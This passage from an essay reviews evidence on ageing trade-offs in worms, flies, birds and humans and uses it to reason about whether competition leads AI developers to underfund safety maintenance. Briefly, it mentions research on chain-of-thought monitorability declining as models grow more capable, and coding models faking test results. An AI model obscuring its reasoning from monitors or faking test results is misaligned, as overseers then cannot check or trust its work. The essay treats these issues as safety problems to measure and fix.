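Williams's idea implies that a mutation that lengthens life should usually do some harm early in life. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in the roundworm *C. elegans*. *A demographic analysis of the fitness cost of extended longevity* (Chen, Senturk and colleagues, 2007) compared survival and reproduction in ordinary worms and two long-lived mutants. Worms with a mutation in the gene *daf-2* lived 111% longer on average and had 18% lower lifetime reproduction. Those with a mutation in *clk-1* lived only 27%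 longer but had 44% lower lifetime reproduction.

The *daf-2* mutants live twice as long as ordinary worms, but their 18% loss of offspring comes early in life, when selection is strongest. In experiments that Austad and Hoffman review, the mutants died out within four generations when they competed with ordinary worms on a constant food supply, and within three when food came and went. Jenkins, McColl and Lithgow (2004), in *Fitness cost of extended lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans*, also found that a *daf-2* mutation dramatically reduced fitness in competition, even under laboratory conditions. Researchers had originally reported normal growth and fertility in the strain used in that experiment.

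Some costs appear only in harsher conditions. Worms with a mutation in a third gene, *age-1*, live 65% longer and competed equally well with ordinary worms when food was plentiful, but they quickly went extinct when food was intermittent. Austad and Hoffman describe a similar result in mice that lack the gene *p66shc*. In the laboratory, these mice are healthier than ordinary mice in several ways, although a follow-up study could not confirm an early report that they live longer. Researchers released both kinds of mice into a large outdoor enclosure in western Russia. Over 13 months, the ordinary mice nearly tripled in number, while the mice without the gene fell to about a quarter of their original number.

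Austad and Hoffman conclude that antagonistic pleiotropy is very common and perhaps universal, because researchers who have looked seriously for an early disadvantage from life-extending mutations have usually found one. They acknowledge that many reports of such mutations give no information on early fitness.

There are exceptions. Fruit flies with a mutation in the gene *Indy* live longer with no loss of fertility. Frankel and Rogina (2021), in *Evolution, Chance, and Aging*, note that on a normal diet these flies lay more eggs than others, and call this positive pleiotropy, a benefit both early and late in life. Two other genetic changes that lengthen flies' lives, affecting *jnk* and *dFOXO*, also have no obvious effect on fertility.

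Among yeast strains that live longer because of a single deleted gene, 65% did worse than ordinary yeast in direct competition, and about a third showed no clear disadvantage. *Defining molecular basis for longevity traits in natural yeast isolates* also reports that wild strains can live longer without a significant loss of fitness, though it notes that fitness is hard to compare across strains. *Empirical verification of evolutionary theories of aging* describes three long-lived laboratory strains that grew, mated and formed spores just as well as ordinary yeast, and it presents them as evidence that evolution has programmed ageing. This is a minority view, and the strains grew alone in these tests. The worm experiments suggest that competition might have revealed a disadvantage.

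Austad and Hoffman suspect that most of the apparent exceptions have costs that nobody has measured. For example, few researchers check how well the larvae of long-lived flies compete for food, although several studies have found a trade-off between long life and larval competitiveness. They may be right, but their hypothesis is difficult to refute if any exception can be explained by an unmeasured cost. To test it fairly, researchers would need to name the likely costs in advance and measure them under realistic conditions.

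One general reason to expect a hidden drawback is that a mutation that made flies live longer and breed more in the wild should have spread long ago. This reasoning is much weaker for AI. Training methods are only a few years old, so developers may well find some that improve both capability and safety.

### Evidence from people

Austad and Hoffman found no compelling human case in 2018. *APOE-ε4* has since become a leading candidate. *Apolipoprotein-ε4 is associated with higher fecundity in a natural fertility population* (Trumble, Charifson and colleagues, 2023) covers 795 women aged 13 to 90 among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who live by foraging and small-scale farming and have a median of nine births. One in five of the women carried at least one copy of ε4. After allowing for age and body mass, carriers had an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 more children than other women. They had their first child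 about 0.8 years earlier, and the gaps between births were about a quarter of a year shorter.

The estimate is not very precise. One statistical method gave a gain of 0.5 children, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.7. The other gave a gain of 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Women with two copies had 1.4 to 2.1 more children, but there were only about 12 of them, 1.5% of the sample.

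The benefit may also depend on the environment. *Effect of APOE ε4 allele on survival and fertility* (van Exel, Koopman and colleagues, 2017) found that Ghanaian women exposed to high levels of pathogens had more children if they carried ε4. Trumble and colleagues suggest that ε4 helps carriers resist infection, which leaves more energy for growth and pregnancy. They also summarize earlier work that found no benefit in small studies in Italy, Poland and Denmark, or in a Ghanaian group with low pathogen exposure.

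*Apolipoprotein E Polymorphism and Reproductive Patterns Among Postreproductive Women* (Bartecka, Galbarczyk and colleagues, 2026) found no significant fertility advantage for carriers among 360 women in rural Poland, a farming population with large families and historically limited contraception. Carriers averaged 4.4 children and other women 4.2. The margin of error is roughly half a child in either direction, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one among the Tsimane.

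Selection may also act on the late harm. Older Tsimane help feed their children and grandchildren, so a woman who stays healthy after menopause can still increase the number of her descendants. Trumble and colleagues suggest that this may have favoured the less harmful ε3 version. Counting only an individual's own future births would miss this effect.

Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, searched much more widely. They analysed 276,406 unrelated people of British ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and 583 genetic variants that earlier research had linked to reproduction. For each variant, they compared the chance of surviving to age 76 between people with two copies of one version and people with two copies of the other.

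In 123 cases, the variant significantly affected survival. The version that favoured reproduction was associated with lower survival in 98 of these and with higher survival in the other 25, about a fifth. When Long and Zhang drew random sets of 583 similar variants, an average of 25 per set affected survival, with no clear tendency to raise or lower it. Reproductive variants were therefore about five times as likely as random ones to affect survival.

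The combined effect was moderate. People in the top third of genetic scores for an early first birth had an 80.0% chance of surviving to 76, compared with 83.9% in the bottom third. Higher scores were also associated with lower survival among people with the same number of children, so the harm did not come only from having and raising children.

Long and Zhang then looked for signs that selection was spreading these variants, as antagonistic pleiotropy requires. Between the birth cohorts of the early 1940s and those of the late 1960s, the version that favoured reproduction became significantly more common in 12 of the 98 cases and less common in two. Only six of these changes, all increases, passed a further test for chance. This is modest support, especially since the cohorts span less than a generation.

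The study also leaves open how the two effects are connected. Long and Zhang mention that a variant might shorten people's education, which could lead them to have children earlier and also shorten their lives. Such a link could disappear if society were organised differently. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average, and the results may not hold for people of other ancestries. Even so, *Direct link established between fertility related genes and lifespan* quotes Austad describing the results as the first strong evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy in humans.

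### What would show a real link in AI

A possible example in AI is training progress that also makes a model's reasoning harder to observe. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect this trend to continue as models become more intelligent, although they call their measures imperfect proxies.

Two trends that rise together do not prove a link, because developers change many things between one model and the next. Drawing on the worm experiments, researchers could run a better test by training pairs of models that differ in a single method and checking whether that method both raises capability and makes the reasoning harder to follow. They would repeat this at several developers, since an accidental fault at one company would not show up at the others.

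They would then try to remove the cost while keeping the gain. If every way of making the reasoning easier to follow also removed the added capability, the two effects would be linked in Williams's sense. If extra training could make the reasoning easier to follow without reducing capability, the developer would have an ordinary budget decision about whether to pay for that training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that additional training substantially restored observability in models that had lost it, which suggests a budget decision as long as the models remain equally capable.

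## Experiments and natural comparisons on the evolution of lifespan

The long-lived worms and mice carry single mutations, and natural selection may seldom lengthen life that way. Breeding experiments test the effect of selection more directly by changing which traits it favors in an ordinary, genetically varied population and then measuring how lifespan evolves. Most use fruit flies, which can complete a generation in two weeks.

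### Breeding only from old flies

The experimenter splits one large population of flies into several lines. In the control lines, she starts each new generation from the eggs of young adults. In the selected lines, she discards the early eggs and waits for weeks, so that only flies still alive and fertile contribute to the next generation. After many generations, she raises flies from every line under identical conditions, often for a generation or two before measuring them, so that the age of the parents doesn't affect the comparison. Then she records how long the flies live and how many eggs they lay when young. She needs several lines of each kind because chance can make one line live longer than another.

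An example with invented numbers shows why lifespan should change. A population contains a fast type of fly and a durable type, and offspring are always the same type as their parents. The durable type lays 20% fewer eggs when young but is twice as likely to be alive and laying at ten weeks. It starts as 10% of the population. After five generations, it falls to about 3.5% if each generation is bred only from early eggs, or rises to about 78% if each is bred only from eggs laid in week ten. Had there been no durable flies at the start, breeding from old flies would not have lengthened lifespan until a suitable mutation arose.

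### Two long-running experiments

Before the 1980s, biologists had tested whether breeding from older animals postpones aging, with inconsistent results and little replication. Rose (1984), in *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster*, reported a replicated experiment. The flies descended from a wild population in South Amherst, Massachusetts, and had been bred in the laboratory on a 14-day schedule for more than 130 generations. In February 1980, Rose founded ten populations from this stock. He kept five on the old schedule and gradually postponed breeding in the other five until the females were breeding at ten weeks old, counted from the egg. According to *AEGIS*, a paper that repeats the experiment in simulation, the study covered 50 generations of the control lines and 15 of the late-bred ones. The late-bred flies consistently aged later.

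Rose's doctoral student Edward Hutchinson measured the same lines after roughly 25 late-bred generations. *Quantitative Genetics of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila melanogaster* (Hutchinson, 1990) reports that in the only lifespan test that used all five pairs of lines, late-bred females lived 62.5 days on average, 25% longer than the control females' 50.1 days. Late-bred females lived 25% to 92% longer than controls across five tests, and late-bred males lived 45% to 63% longer across three. Late-bred females also survived longer without food, 68 hours compared with 47 for controls in one test.

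Leo Luckinbill and colleagues published a similar experiment in 1984, but they bred their control lines from flies of random ages, whereas Rose had bred his only from young ones. In *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila*, Fabian, Garschall and colleagues (2018) studied four of the selected lines and two of the controls after at least 144 generations of selection. The selected flies live about 40–50% longer than the controls and lay fewer eggs early in life. Arking, who worked with Luckinbill on the original study, reported that after 25 generations of selection, the average lifespan of a selected line exceeded the maximum lifespan of the controls. He attributed the whole increase to a later onset of ageing.

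Frankel and Rogina note that several laboratories independently lengthened flies' lives by selecting for late reproduction, and that selecting for earlier reproduction shortened them. *Selection for Early Reproduction Leads to Accelerated Aging and Extensive Metabolic Remodeling* (Hubert, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) confirms the shortening. The lengthening has also held up in far larger experiments. *Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense* (Gamboa-Santarosa, Crestani and colleagues, 2026) used ten populations per treatment and describes the effect on lifespan as reliable.

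### Killing adults at different rates

Late breeding doesn't test Williams's hypothesis about the death rate, because it changes the age at which reproduction counts. Stephen Stearns and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly, in work published in 2000, by imposing high or low mortality on adult flies and letting the populations evolve. The flies that faced high mortality evolved shorter lives and did more of their reproduction early, as Williams had predicted. Gasser, Kaiser and colleagues (2000), in *Life-History Correlates of Evolution Under High and Low Adult Mortality*, used the same long-term experiment to study the physiology behind the changes.

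This is consistent with the mathematical result that danger at every age leaves selection unchanged in a growing population, because the extra deaths were only among adults. If extra danger τ begins at maturity (age α), it multiplies the chance of surviving to a later age x by e^(−τ(x−α)) instead of e^(−τx). The growth rate r then falls by less than τ. Later offspring are discounted at the rate r + τ, which is now higher than the original r, so they lose value relative to early ones. As in the fly experiment that de Vries and colleagues imagined, the effect can disappear if the remaining adults survive better.

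If the comparison with companies holds, a threat that mainly affects developers that have already released products should reduce safety maintenance, even in a growing market.

### Crossing diet with age at breeding

Wild animals face several pressures at once, but most of the fly experiments changed only one. May, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2019) varied both larval diet and breeding age in *Adaptation to developmental diet influences the response to selection*. They mixed flies from six European populations to provide plenty of genetic variation, then set up 24 lines. The larvae in each line ate one of three diets, containing 25%, 100% or 250% of the standard amount of sugar and yeast, and all adults ate the standard food. Within each diet, four lines bred two to four days after emerging as adults and four bred at 16 to 18 days.

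By the last lifespan test, the early lines had gone through 38 generations and the late lines through 19. Late breeding had lengthened life in both sexes on every diet, but the size of the gain depended on the diet. Among flies adapted to the poor diet, for example, late breeding lengthened males' lives by less than it did on the standard diet. The gap between early and late lines was also narrower in females, but this was because the early lines had become longer-lived.

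May and colleagues conclude that neither genetic nor physical constraints on lifespan are absolute. A developer's equivalent of the larval diet might be its early funding and staff, which could affect how strongly it responds to a later reward for upkeep.

### The unreliable early cost

Antagonistic pleiotropy and disposable soma theory both predict that longer-lived flies should be less fertile when young. The experiments have found this drop in early fertility much less consistently than they have found the gain in lifespan.

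| Lines and source | Generations of late breeding | Lifespan compared with controls | Early fertility compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckinbill's lines (Fabian and colleagues) | 144 or more | 40–50% longer | Lower |
| Rose's lines (Hutchinson) | About 25 | 25–92% longer in females | 10% lower in the largest test, no clear difference in four others |
| Rose's lines (Mackay's laboratory, 2015) | More than 170 | 70% longer | Higher |
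| Diet experiment (May and colleagues) | Up to 19 | Longer on every diet | No consistent difference |

The third row comes from the laboratory of the geneticist Trudy Mackay, which has maintained Rose's lines. After more than 170 generations, the late-bred flies were more productive than the controls at every age.

Part of the explanation is that egg-laying depends heavily on how researchers measure it. May and colleagues tested the same standard-diet lines twice. In the first test, early-bred flies reproduced more than late-bred ones in the middle period and less in the last one. The second test showed the reverse. The first test used one pair of flies per vial and the second used two, and the flies in the second test had developed considerably faster. Either difference might have been enough to reverse the pattern.

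Armand Leroi, Rose and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 1994. The reduction in early fertility in Rose's lines seemed to have disappeared or even reversed over the years, and they found that whether it appeared depended strongly on the laboratory conditions of the test. If a test shows no reduction, its conditions may therefore have been too easy, as they were for the worms that lost out only when food was scarce. Selection may also have produced improvements without a trade-off over many generations. Egg counts under one set of conditions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

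### Controls and crowding

Rose's control lines were not a neutral baseline because, as Hutchinson explains, flies on a 14-day schedule are under strong selection for early performance. Some of the difference in lifespan between the lines may therefore come from the controls having become unusually short-lived, rather than from the selected flies having become longer-lived. Luckinbill's random-age controls reduce this problem, and they still lived much shorter lives than the selected flies.

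Laboratory stocks are unusual in other ways. In *Natural Selection in a Bottle*, Houle and Rowe (2003) studied flies that had spent more than 600 generations on a fixed schedule. On such a schedule, some dates matter a great deal and others not at all, which rarely happens in nature.

Selection can also fail because differences between the flies stay hidden. F. A. Lints and colleagues bred from older flies without getting the expected increase in lifespan. Hutchinson credits Luckinbill and Clare with the likely explanation that genetic differences in lifespan show up less when larvae are uncrowded, as Lints's were. Selection for AI safety upkeep could fail in the same way while nobody is attacking, and waiting longer before comparing developers would not help.

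Late performance can also decline without any early gain. In an experiment by Laurence Mueller that Hutchinson describes, late fertility fell when it no longer affected fitness, but early reproduction did not change. When Rose and colleagues returned late-bred flies to early breeding, some traits that had changed did not revert. Both results fit mutation accumulation.

### Where the longer life came from

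The selected lines responded within 15 to 25 generations because most of the useful variation was already present. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl had shown that wild flies differ in lifespan and pass the difference on to their offspring, according to *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability* (Bylino, Ogienko and colleagues, 2024).

Fabian and colleagues found strong, consistent differences between selected and control flies in 868 genes. They compared their list with lists from Rose's lines and from Remolina's 50-generation experiment (2012). Only 20 genes appeared on all three lists, more than expected by chance but still few, so the populations had mostly evolved longer lives through different genetic changes.

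Genes for immune defence were unusually common on Fabian's list. The long-lived flies survived fungal, bacterial and viral infections better than the controls, although with age they tended to turn down certain immune genes during an infection. When the researchers overactivated the same part of the immune system in ordinary flies, the flies died much sooner. Better upkeep in these lines therefore seems to have involved better control of a defence, not simply more of it. An AI developer that tracks only its spending on monitoring could miss a similar improvement.

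Late-bred flies withstand starvation and drying out better than controls. *Selection on stress resistance increases longevity in Drosophila melanogaster* (1992) reports that flies selected directly for those two abilities also lived longer.

### Opossums and guppies

Outside the laboratory, researchers look for populations of one species that have faced different levels of danger. Steven Austad compared Virginia opossums on Sapelo Island, off the coast of Georgia, with opossums on the mainland. The island had been separate for thousands of years and had few predators. Its opossums lived longer, aged more slowly by several measures and had smaller litters, as Williams's hypothesis predicts.

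David Reznick and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the guppies of Trinidad. In the laboratory, they raised guppies from downstream sites, where a predatory fish lives, and from upstream sites isolated from it. According to *Genetic and Pharmacological Factors That Influence Reproductive Aging in Nematodes*, the downstream guppies lived longer, started breeding earlier, produced young faster and stayed fertile to a greater age. Their swimming ability did decline faster with age, as predicted.

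The guppy study is stronger than the opossum study in one respect, because its fish grew up under the same conditions, so the differences between them were probably inherited. Austad studied wild opossums on one island and at one mainland site, and the two places may have differed in other ways besides their predators.

Crowding could reconcile the two cases, since it can change how outside danger affects ageing. Where predators keep guppies scarce, the survivors have more food and room, and may benefit more from a durable body. But such an explanation is easy to find once the result is known. A fair test would first measure crowding at each age, then predict which population should age faster.

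Hutchinson cites a plant comparison that supports Austad's side. Annual meadow grass from short-lived habitats, where few plants survive to old age, aged faster and reproduced more when young than the same species from permanent pastures.

### Moving the date for a company

Changing the age at which flies breed has altered lifespan far more predictably than differences in danger have in nature. In the late-breeding experiments, researchers selected for reproduction at later ages rather than for repair itself, and the flies evolved longer lifespans within tens of generations. By analogy, how much safety maintenance a developer does could depend on when investors, customers or regulators judge it.

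The speed of the flies' response does not carry over to AI developers. The flies changed over generations because some left more offspring than others. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they haven't existed long enough to go through tens of rounds of failure and replacement. But their executives can change a budget within a week if they expect to be judged differently. A fly also has to stay alive until the breeding date, whereas a company that knows when it will be inspected can neglect its safeguards and repair them just beforehand.

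The effect of a late count also depends on what it includes. In *Intralocus sexual conflict can resolve the male-female health-survival paradox* (2018), Archer, Recker and colleagues selected a related species of fly for late male fertility only. After 12 generations, females' lifespan had fallen most in the populations where late male fertility had risen most. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment had five populations and no conventional control lines. A late review that covered, for example, a developer's reliability but ignored misuse of its models could likewise weaken protection against misuse.

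The experimenters threw early eggs away, so flies gained nothing by reproducing early, whereas a developer can reinvest early revenue. Consider again the two developers whose budgets grow by 50% and 30% a year, the faster one spending less on upkeep. After five years the faster one is about twice as large, so the careful one comes out ahead on average only if neglect has a more than 51% chance of ruining its rival by then. That is equivalent to a risk of about 13% a year, and if the risk is constant, this annual threshold is the same whether they are judged after two years or ten. Judging them later helps the careful developer only if the harm from neglect comes too late for an earlier judgement to include it.

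## Whether growth really comes at the expense of repair

The argument that competition leads to too little upkeep depends on the premise that upkeep and growth draw on the same limited resources. The toy model of repair was built on this premise, and the fly experiments supported it only unevenly, since long-lived flies often laid as many early eggs as the controls. A more direct test is to make animals work harder at reproduction and see whether they die sooner.

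### Adding chicks to the nest

Researchers can run this test on wild birds by adding chicks to some nests, removing them from others, and recording which parents are still alive a year later. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combines 58 estimates from such experiments with 20 from studies of natural differences in clutch size, covering 30 species in all.

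Parents with experimentally enlarged broods survived less well, but parents that naturally laid larger clutches survived better. Winder and colleagues expressed each increase as a proportion of the species' average clutch, because a second chick can double the parents' work, while a twelfth adds little. On this scale, the effect on the log odds of survival was −0.27 in the experiments and +0.39 in the observational studies. For a bird with a 50% chance of surviving the year, adding an average clutch to its nest would lower that chance to about 43%. A bird that naturally laid that many more eggs would have a chance of about 60%.

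Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of −0.50 to −0.04 and 0.06 to 0.71. When Winder and colleagues measured the effects per egg instead, neither alone differed clearly from zero, but they still differed clearly from each other.

Winder and colleagues also projected the lifetime output of hypothetical birds that reared larger broods every year. At the average effect on parents' survival per egg, −0.05, the extra chicks made up for the lost years of life and usually slightly outweighed them. They conclude that the effect is negligible unless parents go beyond the range of clutch sizes and survival rates found in nature. But at −0.15, close to the pessimistic end of the margin of error, larger broods reduced lifetime output in almost all cases.

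If upkeep has a similarly small effect on AI developers' growth, the careful ones will fall behind only slowly. In the earlier example, a developer growing by 50% a year was twice as large after five years as a more careful one growing by 30%. If the careful developer grew by 49% instead, its rival would be only about 3% larger after five years.

Raising more young can also harm things other than the parents' survival. *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* (Maklakov and Chapman, 2019) describes collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland that reared enlarged broods and then laid smaller clutches later in life. In several mammals, mothers with enlarged litters survived as well as others, but their young were smaller or more likely to die. A developer that expands without cutting upkeep might likewise end up with worse products or exhausted staff, and its upkeep budget would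 not show this.

### How a larger budget hides the trade-off

In 1986, the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong explained how animals that reproduce more can also survive better, even if reproduction takes resources away from repair. Animals differ in how much food they find as well as in how they divide it. One that finds plenty can put more into both reproduction and repair than one that finds little.

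The same can happen with two AI developers:

| | Budget | Share spent on upkeep | Upkeep | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer developer | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Poorer developer | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |

Within each company, every unit that managers spend on upkeep is one they cannot spend on growth. If the richer developer matched the other's 20%, its growth spending would fall from 90 to 80. An analyst who compared only the two companies' totals could miss this trade-off and conclude that growth and upkeep go together, because the richer developer spends more on both. The richer developer may also need more upkeep because it has more models and users. If the need rises in proportion to growth spending, its 10 units provide less than half as much protection as the poorer developer's 8.

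According to *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, van Noordwijk and de Jong's model predicts a visible trade-off only when individuals differ more in how they divide resources than in how much they acquire. The comparison can be made exact. Let A be a developer's budget and s its upkeep share, so that it spends sA on upkeep and (1 − s)A on growth. If budgets and shares vary independently across developers, the covariance between upkeep and growth is

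V_A · s̄(1 − s̄) − (Ā² + V_A) · V_s,

where Ā and s̄ are the average budget and share, and V_A and V_s are their variances. A positive covariance means that developers that spend more on one also tend to spend more on the other. Differences in budgets push the covariance up, and differences in shares push it down.

Suppose there are four developers, one for each combination of a budget of 40 or 100 and an upkeep share of 10% or 20%, and each spends the rest of its budget on growth. The covariance between growth spending and upkeep spending is about +100, so the two appear to rise together. If the budgets were 65 and 75 instead, the covariance would be about −9, and the trade-off would be visible. Comparing developers whose budgets differ severalfold is therefore likely to hide the trade-off, however strong it is within each company.

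Differences in general health can also hide the trade-off. Cattelan and Valenzano (2026), in *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*, collected sperm from male turquoise killifish, which live for only a few months, and used it to fertilise eggs in the laboratory. Young males whose embryos survived better lived longer. A rise in embryo survival from 25% to 75% predicted a 17% longer life. Embryo survival did not predict lifespan when the sperm was collected at later ages, which Cattelan and Valenzano attribute partly to the early deaths of the weakest males.

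They conclude that differences in quality, not reproductive trade-offs, explain why some males outlive others. But they did not change how much effort any male put into reproduction, so differences in quality could still be hiding a cost, as they were in the birds. The early deaths would also have a counterpart among AI developers if neglecting maintenance had already ruined some companies, because a study of the survivors would then underestimate the harm of neglect.

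### Costs that appear in hard times

Researchers have disputed for more than a century whether reproduction shortens human lives. In *Mothers facing greater environmental adversity experience increased costs of reproduction*, Young, Postma and colleagues (2025) used Finnish parish records to follow 4,684 mothers, some of whom lived through the famine of 1866–68. They estimated each woman's reproductive effort from several measures, including how many children she had and how many years she spent raising them. They compared women who died before the famine, women born after it, and women who lived through it as children, during their reproductive years or later in life.

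Having more children was linked to a shorter life only among mothers who were of reproductive age during the famine. In that group, mothers with one child had a life expectancy of 71.6 years, compared with 64.3 for those with 15, a loss of about half a year per additional child. In the other four groups, reproductive effort had no clear effect on lifespan.

Young and colleagues studied only one famine, and Finland began to industrialise soon afterwards, so they cannot prove that the famine caused the difference. The contrast with women who lived through the famine as children was also not statistically clear. But the study included only women who survived to about 45, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was, because it leaves out any who died in childbirth or soon after.

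*Symbionts unmask the latent trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Reyes, Malik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in burying beetles, which raise their young on the carcasses of small animals and often carry mites that breed on the same carcass. In the experiment, some females bred with mites and others without. A larger brood was associated with a lower risk of death among females without mites, but a higher risk among females with mites. Reyes and colleagues controlled which females had mites but not how many young each one raised, so differences in quality between females could still have affected the results within each group.

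Hard conditions can make breeding more dangerous without making it use more energy. Barracho, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Survival costs of reproduction are independent of energy costs in a seabird*, followed pelagic cormorants in Alaska for 16 years. Successful breeders survived less well than other birds after just one of the breeding seasons. The researchers also estimated how much energy 58 males used while rearing chicks in four of the years. Energy use varied from year to year, but the variation did not match the survival cost, and males that used more energy were no less likely to return.

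By analogy, AI developers might show little conflict between growth and upkeep while funding and computing power are plentiful. The conflict could appear when either runs short, and a study that covered only good years would not detect it.

### Sterile animals

Disposable soma theory predicts that an animal that does not reproduce should have more energy for repair and live longer. This is true of mammals on average. Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* (2025) describes research that combined data on 117 species in zoos and aquariums with 71 published studies and found that contraception or sterilisation lengthened life by about 10%.

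But among males, only castration lengthened life; vasectomy, which prevents a male from fathering young but leaves his testosterone intact, did not. Castrated males were also less likely to die from aggression or risk-taking, so part of their gain came from safer behaviour rather than better repair. The results for females fit the energy explanation better. Several methods of sterilisation lengthened their lives, and sterilised females died less often from infections, perhaps because pregnancy and milk production divert energy from immune defence.

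Experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans* show that sterility alone does not lengthen life. Harel (2025), in *Scaling life as an interspecies hallmark of aging*, explains that worms live longer if researchers remove only the germ line, but not if they remove the whole reproductive organ. Both operations leave the worm sterile and save it the energy of producing offspring, so the difference suggests that a signal from the tissue left after the first operation lengthens life. *C. elegans ageing is accelerated by a self-destructive reproductive programme* reports that removing the germ line greatly lengthened the lives of hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs, but only marginally affected females.

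In *Sex-dependent regulation of vertebrate somatic growth and aging by germ cells*, Abe, Ino and colleagues (2024) removed the germ cells of killifish. Both sexes grew larger, but the median lifespan of females fell by 10%, while males lived 13% longer on average. In females, oestrogen fell and a growth-promoting hormone signal became stronger, which may explain their earlier deaths. Energy saved on reproduction would not alone explain why lifespan changed in opposite directions in the two sexes.

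A second killifish experiment compared different kinds of infertility. According to *The killifish germline regulates longevity and somatic repair in a sex-specific manner* (2024), females repaired damage better if they had no germ cells, but not if they had germ cells that could not mature. Harel, whose laboratory did this work, concludes that the presence of the germ line, and not merely the energy it uses, affects ageing.

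Resources saved on reproduction therefore do not automatically go into repair. The sterile killifish put at least some of theirs into growing larger. Similarly, when a developer cancels a product, managers can assign the freed engineers to another product instead of to upkeep.

### Scarce energy or bad timing

Maklakov and Chapman argue that biologists have relied too much on scarce energy to explain ageing. In their alternative, the developmental theory of ageing, bodies deteriorate because processes that are well tuned for early life continue at the wrong level later, when selection is too weak to correct them. If they are right, adjusting a process at the right age could lengthen life without reducing growth or reproduction, which should be impossible if scarce energy is the problem.

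Their main evidence comes from the worm gene *daf-2*. The long-lived mutants described earlier carry an altered version from birth, whereas Andrew Dillin and colleagues reduced the gene's activity at different ages. Worms treated from the egg or early larval stage lived longer but had fewer offspring early in life. Worms treated only after they matured had the same increase in lifespan and reproduced normally. Other researchers screened 2,700 genes involved in worm development and found 64 that were harmful to switch off in young worms but lengthened life when switched off in adults.

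Old worms can even spend energy damaging their own bodies. Maklakov and Chapman describe how they keep turning gut tissue into yolk after they have stopped producing eggs. The gut wastes away and the yolk goes unused. Stopping this process would both save resources and protect the worm.

The timing of castration also matters in mice. Maeyens, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneficial early, harmful later*, castrated males at 20, 60 or 240 days old, and median lifespan rose by 19%, 26% and 33% respectively. If the benefit came from saved energy, the earliest operation should have helped most, but it helped least. Maeyens and colleagues suggest that substances from the testes help males survive early in life and harm them later.

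The energy account began with the accuracy of protein-making, and one experiment challenges it there. In *Mistranslation protects against lifespan reduction due to mating in Drosophila melanogaster females*, Branco, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied fruit flies carrying one of two added genes that cause errors in their proteins. Mated females with the added genes lived a median of 54 and 51 days, compared with 42 days for both sets of controls. They did not lay fewer eggs, although the egg counts covered only 8 to 12 females per group and could have missed a modest drop. The errors may activate defences that also protect against other damage.

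Like Austad and Hoffman, Maklakov and Chapman accept that a longer life may have undetected drawbacks, which could include weaker offspring. So far, the offspring of worms that were treated in adulthood have lived as long as other worms and reproduced more. Maklakov and Chapman expect both scarce energy and poorly tuned physiology to contribute to ageing, in proportions that differ between species.

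A developer can also keep a practice for too long. For example, letting every engineer open every server helps a company of 20 people work quickly but is a serious security risk in a company of several thousand. Restricting access may cost little, and a larger security budget would not help if nobody reviewed the old rule. But finding outdated rules takes staff time, so the budget still matters.

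### Safety work that also improves the product

Safety maintenance competes less with growth when it also helps a developer grow. For example, vetting training tasks can help prevent coding models from faking test results. This makes the models safer and can also increase sales, because faked results frustrate customers. Stronger security protects the public and also the developer's trade secrets.

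Other upkeep costs money and earns little in return. Most customers gain nothing from a filter against biological weapons, and it inconveniences them when it blocks a harmless question. Searching old transcripts for incidents also adds little to this year's revenue.

Suppose a round of retesting costs $1 million and finds faults whose repair brings in $700,000 of extra sales. The net cost to growth is $300,000. If the repairs brought in $1.2 million, even a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the tests, and competition would encourage it to. Competition should therefore do the most damage to upkeep that customers don't notice or pay for.

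Maintenance that helps sales does so only up to a point. The first round of tests may find many faults that annoy customers, while the tenth finds mostly rare dangers. A developer guided by sales would stop somewhere in between, and any further testing would take resources away from growth. Work that improves both safety and sales therefore raises the level of maintenance that competition will support, but above that level growth and maintenance still conflict.

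This overlap also makes safety budgets harder to interpret, because a developer could inflate its own by including work it would have done anyway to improve the product. To measure the trade-off, researchers would need to separate that work from upkeep with no commercial return.

### Data that would reveal the trade-off

Comparing developers' existing budgets is like comparing birds' natural clutch sizes, and is likely to show mainly which companies are rich. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* argues that only experiments can show such trade-offs unequivocally.

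A large developer could test this internally by choosing half of its product teams at random and requiring them to spend an extra 10% of their time on retesting, without more staff or computing power. After a year, it would compare the two halves' release dates, sales and safety faults. Any slowdown would show how much the retesting reduced growth after accounting for its benefits to the product. The developer would have to stop teams from borrowing help from one another, since that would spread the slowdown to other teams and hide it. The experiment could not show whether the whole company would lose customers to rivals.

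Outside researchers could study the effects of changes that developers did not choose. A new legal requirement that applied to only some developers would resemble adding chicks to some nests. Researchers could compare each company with its own past to remove the effect of lasting differences in wealth, and use the exempt companies to account for industry-wide changes. A sudden shortage of computing power would show which work managers cut first, which would be especially informative if the burden of upkeep, like the burden of children in Finland, appears mainly in hard times.

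Anthropic's transfer of product engineers to upkeep comes closer to this than a comparison between companies does, because it shows one developer changing how it divides its staff. But Anthropic made the transfer when it did because its exposure was growing, and that growth could also explain any later change in its products or safety record. To separate the effects of the transfer from those of the growth, researchers would need monthly records of staff hours and computing power for each kind of work, starting well before the transfer, and similar records from developers that made no such change.

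## Whether competition between AI developers works like natural selection

Selection could lower the average share of resources that AI developers spend on safety maintenance, even if no developer changed its policy. The size of this effect depends on how stable those policies are and on what investors and customers reward.

### What selection needs

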